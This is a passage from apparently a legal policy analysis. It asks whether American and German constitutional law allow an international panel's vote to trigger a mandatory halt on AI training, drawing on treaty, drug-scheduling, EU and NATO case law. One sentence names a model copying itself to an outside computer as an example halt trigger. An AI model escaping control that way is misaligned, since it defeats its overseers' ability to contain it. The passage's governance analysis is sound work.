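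Congress wrote adjustments into domestic law by defining the Montreal Protocol in the U.S. Code (2013) to include "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto". Another section requires the EPA to issue a stricter timetable if the parties modify the Protocol to phase out a substance faster than American law does. The EPA must first invite public comment, but it cannot decline to act. This is a dynamic reference, meaning that the statute adopts an outside decision as it changes over time, and it is the closest thing in American environmental law to a trigger vote. In 1993 the EPA used this section to move the end of production of chlorofluorocarbons, then common refrigerants, from 2000 to 1996, after the parties had agreed on the earlier date in Copenhagen.

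Knox asked how the judges in the methyl bromide case would treat a lawsuit over an adjustment. They could hardly call it a mere political commitment when the Protocol makes it binding, and Congress had plainly adopted it. Under Randolph's reasoning, they would then face the constitutional problem he had avoided. The government's best answer would be that no company's duty changes until a US agency, the EPA, has published a rule, a step the model halt lacks.

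Congress took a more cautious approach to methyl bromide itself. In October 1998 it told the EPA not to end production before 2005, and to follow a timetable no stricter than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". The amendment became law that day, so Congress could read the timetable it was adopting. Under this wording, a later vote to speed up the phase-out would not tighten the American schedule. Because Congress itself chose the rule, this kind of reference raises no delegation problem, but it would not work for a halt whose date nobody can know in advance.

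The AIM Act, the 2020 refrigerant statute, falls between these approaches. Its schedule resembles the one in the Kigali Amendment but does not change with it. The Congressional Research Service notes that if the parties accelerated the international timetable, the United States would have to consider further measures, such as new legislation or an EPA rule issued in response to a petition. Congress had made a response to treaty changes mandatory in 1990, but the AIM Act leaves the next decision to US institutions.

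### A UN vote on dangerous drugs

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 gives an international vote a more direct effect. The act sorts drugs into five schedules and makes it a crime to sell or possess those drugs without authorisation. Before adding a drug to a schedule, the attorney general must normally ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation, make findings about the drug's potential for abuse and its medical use, and hold a public rulemaking.

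Section 811(d)(1) removes these steps when a treaty that was in force on 27 October 1970 requires the United States to control a drug. The main such treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. The World Health Organization recommends that the parties control a substance, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of member states, accepts or rejects the recommendation by simple majority. The UN Secretary-General then notifies governments, whose duty under the treaty begins when they receive the notice. A country has 90 days to ask another UN body to review the decision.

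Once the treaty duty exists, the attorney general "shall issue an order" controlling the drug under the statute. His only choice is which schedule he considers most appropriate for meeting the obligation. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) exercises this power for him. In *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2016), an order on the synthetic opioid AH-7921, DEA stated that it did not need an evaluation from the health department or any of the usual findings. It concluded on its own that the drug had no accepted medical use in the United States and placed it in schedule I, the strictest.

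In 1970, Congress could read the Single Convention but could not know which drugs the UN commission would add decades later. The model halt would work in much the same way, since Congress would approve the treaty and the penalties but not the timing of the vote.

Even without public comment, an American order can come long after a UN notice. According to DEA, the UN notified the State Department about AH-7921 on 8 May 2015. Orders with the same title from DEA (2017) and DEA (2020) concern acetyl fentanyl and crotonyl fentanyl, and a January 2026 DEA document concerns two nitazene opioids.

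| Drug | UN notice | Publication by DEA | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AH-7921 | 8 May 2015 | 14 April 2016 | 342 |
| Acetyl fentanyl | 17 May 2016 | 7 June 2017 | 386 |
| Crotonyl fentanyl | 7 May 2020 | 2 October 2020 | 148 |
| Two nitazenes | 9 June 2025 | 12 January 2026 | 217 |

The average is about nine months. The figures do not show how fast DEA could act in an emergency, because it can also control a drug temporarily under a separate power. It used that power for the nitazenes 67 days after the UN notice, and a 2018 temporary order on substances related to fentanyl may already have covered crotonyl fentanyl. The UN commission's secretariat also took 89 days to inform Washington of the commission's 12 March 2025 vote on the nitazenes. No drug in the table came under a treaty-based order in anything like 72 hours, so an agency enforcing the model halt would have to work in a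 completely different way.

Congress gave American officials more say under a later treaty, the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971. According to the Federal Register (2026), when the UN notifies the United States of a new listing under it, the health secretary must first determine whether existing American controls meet the treaty's requirements. This extra step allows for delay. The UN gave notice of its vote on the stimulant ethylphenidate in April 2017. The government did not follow the statute's procedure for a temporary order, and DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2024) placed the drug in schedule I only in October 2024.

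Two lawyers who litigate federal drug-scheduling cases have argued that section 811(d)(1) is unconstitutional. They say the UN commission and the World Health Organization in effect write American criminal law, because DEA considers itself bound by the commission's vote. American voters have no control over either body, and DEA cannot reject their decision. The lawyers also consider the section a threat to the states' authority over health and crime. They cite Harry Anslinger, the former head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, who in 1967 urged the Senate to approve the Single Convention partly because its obligations would help resist the legalisation of marijuana.

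These critics have a professional interest in limiting DEA's powers, but their description of the statute is largely right. Their argument is weaker on who makes the final rule. An American official issues each order and chooses the schedule, which affects the penalties. The government could argue that Congress has ordered the official to carry out a treaty obligation, and that the UN vote is the event that shows the obligation exists. The critics would answer that an official who cannot refuse adds little. *Consumers' Research* gives them some support, because the FCC in that case could reject the private company's figures.

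No court appears to have ruled directly on whether Congress may rely on the UN's vote in this way. In *NORML v. DEA* (1977), a marijuana case, the D.C. Circuit read the section as requiring only the minimum level of control that the treaty demands, so DEA had to use the ordinary procedures to impose a stricter schedule. The Supreme Court upheld the separate temporary power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), but Congress had told the attorney general himself what to consider when using that power. The section has survived for more than fifty years, which helps a government defending the halt, but less than a judgment upholding the section would.

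### Diamonds and a presidential objection

Congress came even closer to the model halt's design in the Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003. The act restricts imports of rough diamonds to those traded under the Kimberley Process, an international certification scheme meant to keep rebel armies from financing wars with diamonds. Because this restriction might have broken world trade rules, section 15 kept the act from taking effect until the president certified to Congress that an applicable World Trade Organization (WTO) waiver or UN Security Council decision was in effect.

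President George W. Bush signed the act but objected to this section. He wrote that if it required him to certify as soon as one of the international bodies had acted, it would raise a serious question whether Congress had unconstitutionally delegated legislative power to them. He said he would read the section as giving him broad discretion over whether to certify. The WTO granted a waiver, Bush made the certification in July 2003, and the act took effect.

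Bush objected to a waiver that only removed a legal obstacle to a law Congress wanted, and the act still required a presidential certification. The model halt requires no certification, and its panel would decide that an industry must stop, so a president who took Bush's view would have a much stronger objection to it. But a signing statement does not bind courts, and no court has ruled on this one.

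Bush's solution also fits awkwardly with older cases. In *Field v. Clark*, the president's duty to act on his own finding helped persuade the Court to uphold the sugar tariff. Bush thought a similar duty would make the diamond act suspect because someone else would make the finding. Giving the president discretion after a foreign vote answers Bush's objection. But if Congress gives him no guidance on when to use that discretion, the clause begins to resemble the oil ban that the Court struck down in *Panama Refining*.

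### Judgments of the International Court of Justice

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court addressed part of the question that Edwards had left open. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him of his right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations to have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had violated this right in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. The ICJ required American courts to reconsider these convictions and sentences, even where state procedural rules barred a late claim. In 2005 President Bush instructed state courts to comply.

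Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States under international law, but held that it was not automatically enforceable in American courts. The United Nations Charter provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, which Roberts read as a promise of future action by governments' political institutions. He held that the president could not turn that promise into domestic law on his own, because making law was Congress's job. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

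Under *Medellín*, the treaty alone would probably not be enough to create domestic legal duties for the model halt, and even a presidential order to comply would need a legal basis other than the treaty. Roberts did not suggest that Congress lacked power to give international decisions domestic effect, and the halt's implementing statute would supply the legislation that was missing in Medellín's case.

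Justice Antonin Scalia raised a harder problem during the argument when he asked whether the president and Senate could take away the Supreme Court's power to decide what American treaty obligations are. Law professor John McGinnis has interpreted the ruling as a way to avoid that constitutional problem. The panel in the model halt would decide a technical question rather than interpret a treaty, unless the definition of loss of control was so vague that every vote also settled what the treaty meant.

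Felizardo (2016), in *The Modern Treaty-Executing Power*, proposes a more generous rule, under which a treaty body's decision would become American law with the rank of a federal statute if it follows the treaty's procedures and does not violate the Constitution. The panel's vote could then bind developers without an implementing statute. Judges would have to depart from the approach in *Medellín* to accept this. Even Felizardo thinks the foreign role in writing treaties justifies stricter constitutional scrutiny of the laws that carry them out.

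### Whether the panel's members would be American officers

Some lawyers object to who exercises the power Congress gives international bodies, rather than to how much it gives. The Appointments Clause of the Constitution requires the president, usually with the Senate's consent, to appoint the principal officers of the United States. Congress may let the president, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone exercising significant authority under federal law must be appointed in one of these ways.

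John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, applied this rule to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The convention lets inspectors from an international organisation examine chemical sites, including private American factories. Yoo argued that the inspectors would exercise governmental power over Americans even though the president could neither appoint nor remove them. Congress's implementing act of 1998 weakened this objection by requiring the government to obtain the owner's consent or a warrant before an inspection. American officials and judges therefore decide whether the inspectors may enter.

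Yoo's objection applies more strongly to the trigger panel than to inspectors, who gather information that someone else decides how to use. The panel's vote would itself start a 72-hour period, after which a company that kept training would be breaking federal law. That power very likely counts as significant authority.

The government could reply that the clause does not apply to the members because they hold positions under a treaty, not offices that Congress created. They would only report on an event that Congress had chosen, much as the tobacco growers in *Currin* only voted on whether inspection should begin, and nobody thought the growers were federal officers. This defence again depends on treating the members' vote as a finding of fact.

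### The scholarly dispute

Legal scholars disagree on whether courts should treat international delegations more strictly than delegations to American agencies. Julian Ku, whose work Randolph cited, argues that they should, because international officials have little accountability to American voters and Congress cannot lend them legitimacy through a delegation that is itself constitutionally suspect. He has suggested that courts require an unusually clear statement from Congress before giving such a delegation effect. McGinnis adds that voters know less about what happens in Geneva than in Washington, and so find it harder to hold anyone responsible. He would accept international delegations only in treaties that two thirds of the Senate had approved.

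Edward Swaine, whom Randolph also cited, has compared the growth of international bodies to the rise of federal agencies and takes a more favourable view of their constitutionality. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, is the most detailed reply to the critics. It argues that if the constitutional problem is that someone other than Congress is making law, the identity of the recipient should not matter. Courts have upheld very broad grants to American agencies, and many international grants are narrower. Being able to make binding promises also gives a nation more choices, just as people gain from being able to sign contracts.

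The note also argues that critics exaggerate the loss of control. The United States often has a veto, as it did over the methyl bromide exemptions, which required every party's consent. It can usually leave an organisation, so one that wants to keep such an important member has reason to listen to it. Congress can foresee that international officials may have different priorities, and can refuse to delegate unless the treaty contains suitable safeguards.

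Little of this reassurance applies to the model halt. The United States would have no veto on the panel, and withdrawing would take longer than 72 hours. A threat to leave may influence an organisation over years, but it would not undo a vote that had already stopped a company's training run. The clause could hardly guard against the panel's priorities either, unless Congress defined the threshold precisely. The comparison with domestic law is also less favourable now than it was in 2012, because several justices have since called for a stricter nondelegation test.

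The argument about binding promises suits the halt much better. Developers and governments would be reluctant to stop unless they believed their rivals would stop too. If Congress or the president could reconsider after the vote, other countries might doubt the American promise, and the United States might doubt theirs. This shows why governments might want an automatic clause, but it does not prove that the Constitution permits one. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* acknowledges that the Constitution is not merely a charter to maximise welfare.

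The critics' proposals would not necessarily defeat the halt. According to the note, no scholar had yet proposed a specific, stricter test for the content of an international delegation. Ku would require clear wording and McGinnis a Senate vote. Both requirements would make such delegations harder to enact, but a government with enough political support could satisfy them. Yoo's objection is harder to meet, because neither clear wording nor a large Senate majority would make the panel's foreign members officers appointed by the president.

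## When the German parliament must vote again: the Lisbon judgment

American judges have never settled how much a legislature must know about a future international decision when it consents in advance. Germany's constitutional court set detailed rules on this in 2009, in a case about the European Union (EU), whose laws can bind people and companies directly.

The EU's governments signed the Treaty of Lisbon, which amended the Union's founding treaties, on 13 December 2007. Several of its clauses let the governments change the EU's voting rules, or add to the EU's powers, without a new treaty for national parliaments to ratify. A parliament that approved the treaty would therefore be consenting to changes that nobody had yet proposed.

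The German legislature has two chambers: the Bundestag, which the people elect, and the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the sixteen states, or Länder. The legislature approved the treaty in an act of 8 October 2008. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, challenged the act, as did the Left party's parliamentary group and several other citizens. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 30 June 2009. According to its press release, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), all eight judges agreed on the result and seven agreed on the reasoning.

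### What a voter can demand

The reasoning in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009) begins with Article 38 of the Basic Law, which guarantees the right to elect the Bundestag. That right would mean little if the Bundestag gave away so much power that elections no longer decided anything important. A voter can therefore challenge in court a treaty that weakens parliament. An American court would normally turn such a voter away for lack of a personal injury. The German judges dismissed the suit Gauweiler brought as a member of the Bundestag, but the complaint he brought as a citizen partly succeeded.

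The court also tied the right to vote to Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, which protects democracy and human dignity even against constitutional amendment. A two-thirds majority in both chambers can change most of the Basic Law, but not these principles. Some transfers of power would therefore be void however many politicians supported them. The judges thought only the German people could take Germany into a European federal state.

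Short of that limit, the Basic Law favours international cooperation, and the court accepted, with conditions, that the EU may make binding law. The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it (the principle of conferral), and the states remain the "masters of the Treaties". They must in principle be able to take those powers back, so the judges welcomed the treaty's express right to leave the EU. The legislature also may not create a body that can enlarge its own powers. German lawyers call this ability *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to decide on one's own competence.

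The most important condition for a trigger body is that parliament must be able to tell from the treaty what powers it is handing over. It may not grant a blanket power, least of all one that directly binds people inside Germany. But the judges wrote that an approving act can only outline a programme, and that political developments within it "cannot be determined in advance in every respect". They also expected international institutions to interpret their own powers generously.

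Some clauses let the EU's institutions alter the treaty itself without ratification, so these clauses fall between an ordinary use of power and a new treaty. For such changes, the court developed the idea of responsibility for integration, a continuing duty of the Bundestag and Bundesrat to decide on them themselves, even after approving the original treaty.

The court reserved two checks for itself. In ultra vires review, it examines whether an EU act goes beyond the powers that the states conferred, and in identity review, whether the act touches the unamendable core. An act that failed either test would not apply in Germany. The court first held EU acts to be ultra vires in 2020, in a case about bond purchases.

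### When parliament must act again

The judges applied these principles to each clause that allowed later changes to the treaties. They required more from parliament for clauses that left more open.

| Mechanism | What it allows | What the court required in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified revision | Amending the EU's internal policies, without extending its powers | A statute |
| General bridging clause | Moving from unanimous to majority voting, or to the ordinary legislative procedure, across most policies | A statute |
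| Special bridging clauses | The same kind of change within one defined area | A vote of approval; a statute only for family law |
| Flexibility clause | Acting towards an EU objective where the treaties give no specific power | A statute |
| Extension of the crime list | Adding areas of crime on which the EU may set minimum rules | A statute |
| Emergency brake | Suspending a draft EU law on criminal justice or social security | An instruction from parliament |

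The general bridging clause shows why a single approval was not enough. Many EU decisions in the Council, where national ministers meet, need unanimity, which gives Germany a veto. The clause lets the heads of government unanimously replace that requirement with majority voting, unless any national parliament objects within six months.

The court held that this right to object could not replace ratification. Parliament's advance approval would be democratically legitimate only if, when it ratified the treaty, it could predict how much influence Germany would later lose, both overall and in individual cases. Requiring the governments to agree unanimously did not solve the problem, because the ministers themselves might not see which future vetoes they were giving up. A German representative may therefore agree only after the legislature has passed a statute.

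Special bridging clauses make a similar change in narrower fields, such as parts of foreign policy, employment protection, environmental policy or the EU's long-term budget. The court accepted that the treaty defined these subjects well enough for parliament to know what it was agreeing to. It still required the Bundestag to approve each use, along with the Bundesrat where the change affects the Länder's powers, but a resolution was enough. Family law with cross-border effects, however, needed a statute.

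The flexibility clause, Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers almost every EU policy, whereas its predecessor applied only to the common market. Nobody could therefore say in advance what governments might use it for. The court thought that this came close to a blanket power and to letting the EU extend its own competence, so it upheld the clause only on condition that Germany pass a statute for every use.

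The closest parallel to a trigger that can change with events is in criminal law. The treaty lists areas of serious cross-border crime in which the EU may set minimum rules on offences and penalties, and ministers may unanimously extend the list "on the basis of developments in crime". The judges called this a dynamic blanket empowerment and treated each addition as a new transfer of power that needs its own statute. They were especially strict because criminal law reflects a society's judgment about what deserves punishment, and a prison sentence is among the most severe things a state can do to a person.

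Under all the bridging clauses, parliament may not give its approval "in reserve", before anyone has proposed a particular change, and the government may not treat parliament's silence as consent, even after a deadline has passed.

### The remedy and the new law

The court upheld the act approving the treaty, on condition that parliament complied with these requirements, and also upheld the accompanying constitutional amendments. The defect was in a separate statute on the rights of the Bundestag and Bundesrat in EU affairs, which did not give them enough say over later changes. Germany could not complete its ratification until an adequate law was in force.

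Parliament worked through its summer recess because it wanted Germany to ratify the treaty before Ireland's second referendum on it on 2 October. *The Treaty of Lisbon* (2009), a note by the Bundestag's research service, records that the drafters of the new bills made almost no use of the government's help, and that the European affairs committees of both chambers held a joint public hearing with twelve experts. The Bundestag passed the package on 8 September, and the Bundesrat was due to vote on 18 September. The main part of the package, the Responsibility for Integration Act, is dated 22 September and took effect on 25 September, 87 days after the judgment (Bundestag, *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*, 2009).

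The act, published in English in the Bundestag's *Responsibility for Integration in Matters concerning the European Union*, controls how Germany votes in Brussels. Under section 4, which covers the general bridging clause, the German representative may approve a proposal or abstain only after the necessary statute has entered into force, and must otherwise vote against it. The rule covers abstention because under EU rules an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision. Sections 7 and 8 impose the same requirement for the crime list and the flexibility clause, while sections 5 and 6 require only a Bundestag decision for most special bridging clauses.

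The government must also keep parliament informed. Within two weeks of forwarding an initiative, it must explain its effects and state whether a German statute is necessary. The deadline is shorter for urgent proposals, but the act makes no exception that lets the government agree before asking parliament.

### Objections from the critics

In *The German Constitutional Court says “Ja zu Deutschland!”*, a sharp early criticism of the judgment, the law professors Daniel Halberstam and Christoph Möllers argue that the bridging clauses left nothing uncertain. Everyone knows what majority voting is, and the treaty identifies where the clauses apply, so their effect is "perfectly defined". They add that the states could have adopted majority voting in all these areas at once, and that if parliament could have approved that, it should also have been able to approve the smaller step of allowing the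 change later.

The judges agreed that parliament could estimate the total loss of influence in general terms. But in 2008 it could not assess whether the EU would be democratic enough, at the time of a later switch to majority voting, to justify outvoting Germany. Had the switch been immediate, parliament could have judged existing conditions. This distinction is reasonable, but any long-lasting delegation requires a parliament to guess about the future, and the judges accepted that for the EU's ordinary powers.

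Halberstam and Möllers also attack the court's list of areas especially sensitive for democracy: criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, social policy, and culture. They point out that the list omits civil law and the currency, which both have a strong claim to importance in the history of the German state. They suspect that the judges drew up the list to fit the bridging clauses, and they say it matches them perfectly. The match is not perfect, because one special clause concerns the environment, which is not on the list, and the treaty excludes military decisions from bridging. Still, the court gives little reason for choosing these five areas.

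Halberstam and Möllers's doubts about parliamentary control are more practical. In a parliamentary system the majority normally supports the government, so a compulsory vote may give members little influence while making them answerable for a deal that ministers negotiated. Article 23(3) of the Basic Law already lets the Bundestag state its position on EU business, and they think the court should have relied on that provision. The judges saw public answerability as a benefit because voters can then hold members responsible for the change. They also regarded altering the treaty as a transfer of power, which the Basic Law allows only by statute, so parliament could not leave the matter to the government even if it wanted to.

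Such a rule can backfire, as with the emergency brake, which a minister uses to stop a draft EU law that threatens his country's criminal justice or social security system. Because the court required an instruction from parliament first, the German minister could not object if the Bundestag were deadlocked, and the EU law could go ahead. A compulsory vote protects parliament's influence only where the EU measure cannot go ahead without that vote.

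Halberstam and Möllers consider the court's worry about the flexibility clause plausible but its remedy too broad. Even a routine use of the clause for the common market, which the court had accepted in its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, would now need a German statute. They also note that earlier treaties let governments change details such as the number of EU commissioners without ratification, and that the court had not objected. In practice the judges decide which changes are important enough to require a vote in parliament, and the phrase "sufficiently defined" gives little guidance to anyone drafting a clause.

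Niedobitek, in *The Lisbon Case of 30 June 2009*, challenges the additional German requirement on the basis of EU law. The treaty gives national parliaments six months to object under the general bridging procedure. He reads this as a complete rule that limits their role, which would make the German requirement a breach of the treaty. But the treaty also requires every government to agree, and it is hard to see why a state could not decide for itself how its representative obtains permission to agree. The judges pointed out that a British statute of 2008 also required parliamentary approval.

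Niedobitek also finds it odd that the constitutionality of a treaty should depend on an ordinary statute. He thinks the court should have struck down the defective law and left parliament and government to arrange their relations under the Basic Law. He calls the court's claim to have the final say on EU powers circular, because it rests on the states' position as masters of the treaties, yet those same states agreed to set up a European court to give the final interpretation of EU law. A drafter who wanted an international tribunal to settle disputes about a halt should expect the German court to claim the same right of review.

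### Applying the rules to a trigger vote

The court wrote the Lisbon rules for the EU, and a different article of the Basic Law covers most other treaties. The rules are still the most detailed German guidance on advance consent, and the ban on blanket powers also applies outside the EU. When the court stated the ban, it cited its 1981 decision on Eurocontrol, an air traffic organisation that is not an EU body.

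The best argument for the model halt is that activating it would use a power parliament had already defined. EU institutions adopt regulations by majority vote, and these bind German companies without a new Bundestag statute each time. The judgment leaves that system in place. Every clause for which it required a new German decision changed what the EU could do or how it decided, or suspended its normal procedure. A panel vote that AI had crossed a written threshold would not change the panel's powers or voting rules. Parliament would already have consented to the duty, the compute limit and the 72-hour deadline, leaving only the date open.

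A developer would reply that the halt is the approval "in reserve" that the court forbade, because parliament would be consenting to shut down an activity years before anyone knew which companies would be involved or how valuable or dangerous their work would be. This argument stretches the rule, which concerns consent to future treaty changes. Under the halt, parliament would consent to a specific duty and not need to approve anything later. But the developer could still rely on the wider demand for precision, and the outcome would then depend on how the treaty defined loss of control.

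EU ministers use a power that parliament has approved when they set rules on a crime already on the treaty's list, but they acquire a new power when they add a crime to that list. Similarly, a panel would be using its existing power if it found that a model had done something described in the panel's treaty, such as copying itself to an outside computer. The panel would come close to acquiring a new power if it could decide that some other behaviour had become dangerous enough to justify a halt, as the looser wording in MIRI's draft and in Scholefield and colleagues' proposal would allow.

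The German court might tolerate a looser definition for computing than for crime. Industrial regulation is not among the court's five sensitive areas, and the judges accepted that international bodies need some freedom to interpret their mandates. A developer would answer that the judges also counted measures decisive for fundamental rights among parliament's essential responsibilities, and that an order to stop work interferes with the freedom to run a business. If managers faced prison for ignoring a halt, the court would probably examine the definition more strictly. The German statute should therefore set the offence and the penalty itself.

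The model halt also lacks the safeguard on which the 2009 act depends, a German veto. The act can require Germany's representative to vote no, which blocks a decision that must be unanimous. A panel that decides by majority could outvote the German institute, so a parliamentary instruction to the institute's member would change at most one vote. The instruction would also turn an expert's finding into a political one. Parliament's control would therefore lie almost entirely in the wording it approved at the start, which gives the court a reason to require more precise wording than it would if Germany had a veto.

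The judgment is much stricter about later changes to the arrangement. If the panel could lower the compute limit, add new grounds for a halt or replace a two-thirds vote with a simple majority, it would be changing the terms parliament had consented to. By analogy with the Lisbon rules, Germany would need a new parliamentary decision each time, which would have to be a statute if the change widened the panel's power. A clause under which a change took effect unless the Bundestag objected within thirty days would conflict with the rule that silence is not consent. The model halt avoids most of this difficulty because the legislature sets the compute limit and the panel cannot revise it.

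If the court regarded activation as a new power, Germany would have to pass a statute after the panel's vote, and the 72 hours would almost certainly run out first. Parliament took ten weeks to get the 2009 package through the Bundestag, despite a strong political reason to hurry. It could pass a short act confirming a halt much faster than that complicated package, but both chambers would still have to vote and the president would have to sign it.

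A legal challenge would probably come before ratification, since any voter could claim that the treaty gave away too much. The 2009 order shows that such a suit can delay a treaty without defeating it. Drafters could reduce the risk by including the missing controls in the German implementing statute from the start. The statute could bar Germany from accepting any change to the threshold, the compute limit or the panel's voting rules until the Bundestag and Bundesrat have passed a law approving it. The treaty would have to allow for this, because if other states could impose such changes by majority vote, the changes would take effect internationally even if Germany refused them.

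## German law on treaties outside the European Union

A treaty to halt AI would need the United States and China, so it would almost certainly not be an EU treaty. The Lisbon rules rest largely on Article 23 of the Basic Law, which deals only with the EU. Most other treaties fall under two other articles, which the Federal Constitutional Court has interpreted as leaving the government more freedom.

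Article 59(2) of the Basic Law requires the legislature to approve a treaty by statute if it regulates Germany's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation. A treaty that restricted companies would meet the second condition. The approving statute authorises ratification and gives the treaty effect inside Germany. Article 24(1) allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to international institutions by a statute passed with an ordinary majority, even though such a transfer changes who exercises power under the constitution. One statute can satisfy both articles, but lawyers may dispute which later decisions it covers.

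### Missiles under a foreign president's control

In December 1979 NATO ministers decided to station new American medium-range missiles in Europe. In November 1983 the German government gave its final consent to stationing Pershing-2 and cruise missiles with nuclear warheads on German soil. Only the American president could authorise their use, and Germany had no veto. The president had to consult the allies first, paying particular attention to those from whose territory the weapons might be launched, unless time was too short. The Green party's group in the Bundestag sued because no specific statute had authorised the government's consent.

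In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), the judges rejected the claim by seven votes to one. They held that Article 59(2) applies only to treaties, whereas the government had made a binding declaration under treaties that parliament had already approved. Requiring a statute for every such act would take foreign policy away from the executive, which has the staff and organisation to respond quickly. The judges added that such declarations have no legal effect inside Germany by themselves. A vote that obliged companies to stop work would have such an effect, so this part of the ruling gives little support to the model halt.

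The reasoning on Article 24(1) is more useful. The government argued that it had transferred no sovereign power, but the judges found that Germany had given up its exclusive say over military action from its own territory. Article 24(1) covers transfers to international institutions, not to foreign states, so the judges treated the US president as a "special organ of NATO" when he decided whether to release the missiles. They considered it irrelevant that he might never use the power, that other conditions had to be met first, and that the power did not directly affect individuals.

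By the same reasoning, Germany would transfer power to the trigger panel when it joined the treaty, even if the panel did not vote for another ten years. Parliament would have approved that transfer by statute before ratification, which supports the government's argument that a later vote would only use an existing power.

The judges still had to decide whether the statutes of 1955, by which Germany joined NATO and accepted allied troops, covered the missiles. The North Atlantic Treaty does not mention a power to release nuclear weapons. The judges held that a founding treaty only has to describe its future programme "in a sufficiently specific manner", and that the degree of detail depends on the subject. Detailed military provisions would soon be obsolete because threats and technology change so quickly. Parliament had also known in 1955 about plans for a joint command and about nuclear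 weapons stored in Germany. The judges therefore treated the new missiles as a step within the programme. Only a fundamental change to the programme would have required a new statute.

AI changes at least as fast as weapons technology, and the halt statute would be far more specific than the 1955 legislation. But the judges in the 1984 case tied their tolerance of vague wording to the subject of that case, an alliance's defence planning. The court might expect more detail from a treaty that lets a panel close down part of an industry.

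Justice Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz thought the majority had already gone too far. He wrote that, on the majority's reading, the parliament of 1955 had let the government accept weapons nobody could then imagine, for an unlimited time and in any political situation. He thought the requirement of a statute protected the legislature, and that judges should not relax it on the ground that it was impractical in international relations. His objection is strongest against loosely worded triggers, such as the one in MIRI's draft.

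The majority did not decide whether Germany could transfer a power if it had no influence at all over its use, or if the arrangement discriminated against Germany compared with similar states. This matters for several of the AI proposals. In the model halt, the German institute would at least have a vote. Germany would have less influence under MIRI's draft, which leaves it off the initial council, so a challenger could argue that the 1984 ruling does not cover that draft.

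The Greens had also argued that the missiles endangered people's lives. The judges did not consider this argument, because a parliamentary group in a dispute between state institutions can defend only the Bundestag's rights. A developer could avoid this limit by bringing a constitutional complaint based on its own freedom to run a business.

The ruling remains an important authority. The Bundestag's research service referred to it in a 2024 paper, after the American and German governments announced plans to station new long-range American weapons in Germany.

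### How far a treaty may develop

NATO's leaders approved a new Strategic Concept in Washington in April 1999. The North Atlantic Treaty obliges members to help one another after an armed attack, and the new document also provided for military operations in crises where nobody had attacked a member. The German government approved it without asking the Bundestag to pass a statute, and the parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing party, sued.

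The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) rejected the claim that NATO's 1999 Strategic Concept needed parliament's approval as a treaty amendment. The judges accepted that the crisis operations it described were an important expansion of NATO's tasks that the treaty had not implied. But they did not regard the document as a treaty or an amendment to one, because it had no ratification clause and mostly described threats and intentions in general terms. Members would still decide on each operation by consensus and under their own constitutions. States can amend a treaty without saying so, but the judges would infer this only from a clear inconsistency with the existing text.

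The judges then held that the Bundestag need not consent to a development short of an amendment, even a politically important one. By approving a treaty, parliament also authorises the government to develop it. The government exceeds that authority only if the changes infringe the treaty's "essential structural decisions" or the alliance stops serving peace. In its *Headnote to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 July 2007* (2007), the Federal Constitutional Court likewise found that Germany's part in the expanded mandate of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, did not infringe the Bundestag's rights over treaties.

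In the 2001 judgment, the judges acknowledged that governments could gradually change a treaty in this way, but thought the Bundestag had enough means to resist. It can question ministers, refuse money, pass a resolution asking for changes and decide whether troops may be deployed. *Quo Vadis Democratic Control* (2002) is much more pessimistic, describing two severe blows to parliamentary control of foreign affairs in November 2001. One was Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's decision to combine the vote on sending troops to the war on terrorism with a vote of confidence in his government.

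The judges' reassurance would be weaker for the model halt, because the panel would not need German ministers' agreement. NATO does need it, which is why pressure from the Bundestag on those ministers matters.

The NATO rulings are hard to reconcile with the Lisbon judgment without considering how NATO and EU decisions take effect inside Germany. The 1999 strategy imposed no duty on any German company or citizen, and German soldiers could not take part in an operation until the Bundestag agreed. EU law, by contrast, often binds people directly. The model halt is closer to EU law because the panel's vote would bind the company without a decision by any German institution. A court would therefore probably apply the Lisbon judgment's ban on blanket powers to a transfer under Article 24(1), and rely less on the flexible standard from the NATO cases.

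The NATO cases could still help the government justify smaller changes. If the panel replaced an outdated test with a better one for the same dangerous behaviour, the government could describe this as a development within the approved programme, but it could hardly describe new grounds for a halt that way.

### Regulations and references

Under Article 80(1), a statute may authorise the federal government, a federal minister or the governments of the Länder to issue regulations, and it must specify the content, purpose and scope of that power. A foreign panel is not on the list, so its power would have to rest on Article 24(1). The statute could instead authorise a minister to order the halt by regulation after the panel voted. Article 80(1) would then require parliament to say which companies the minister could stop, for what reason and within what limits.

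German statutes may also refer to outside rules, including EU law. The constitutional principles of democracy, the rule of law and federalism leave only narrow room for dynamic references, which incorporate later changes to those rules. The model halt contains no dynamic reference as long as its own statute defines loss of control, but it would if the statute adopted the panel's definition "as amended from time to time".

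The court dealt with these questions in a case about beef labelling. In March 2010 the owner of a Berlin döner kebab manufacturer had 60 kilograms of fresh beef in cold storage without labels and another 106 kilograms with incomplete ones. EU rules required labels that made the meat traceable. A local court fined him 25,000 euros. On appeal, the Berlin regional court doubted that the offence was constitutional and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

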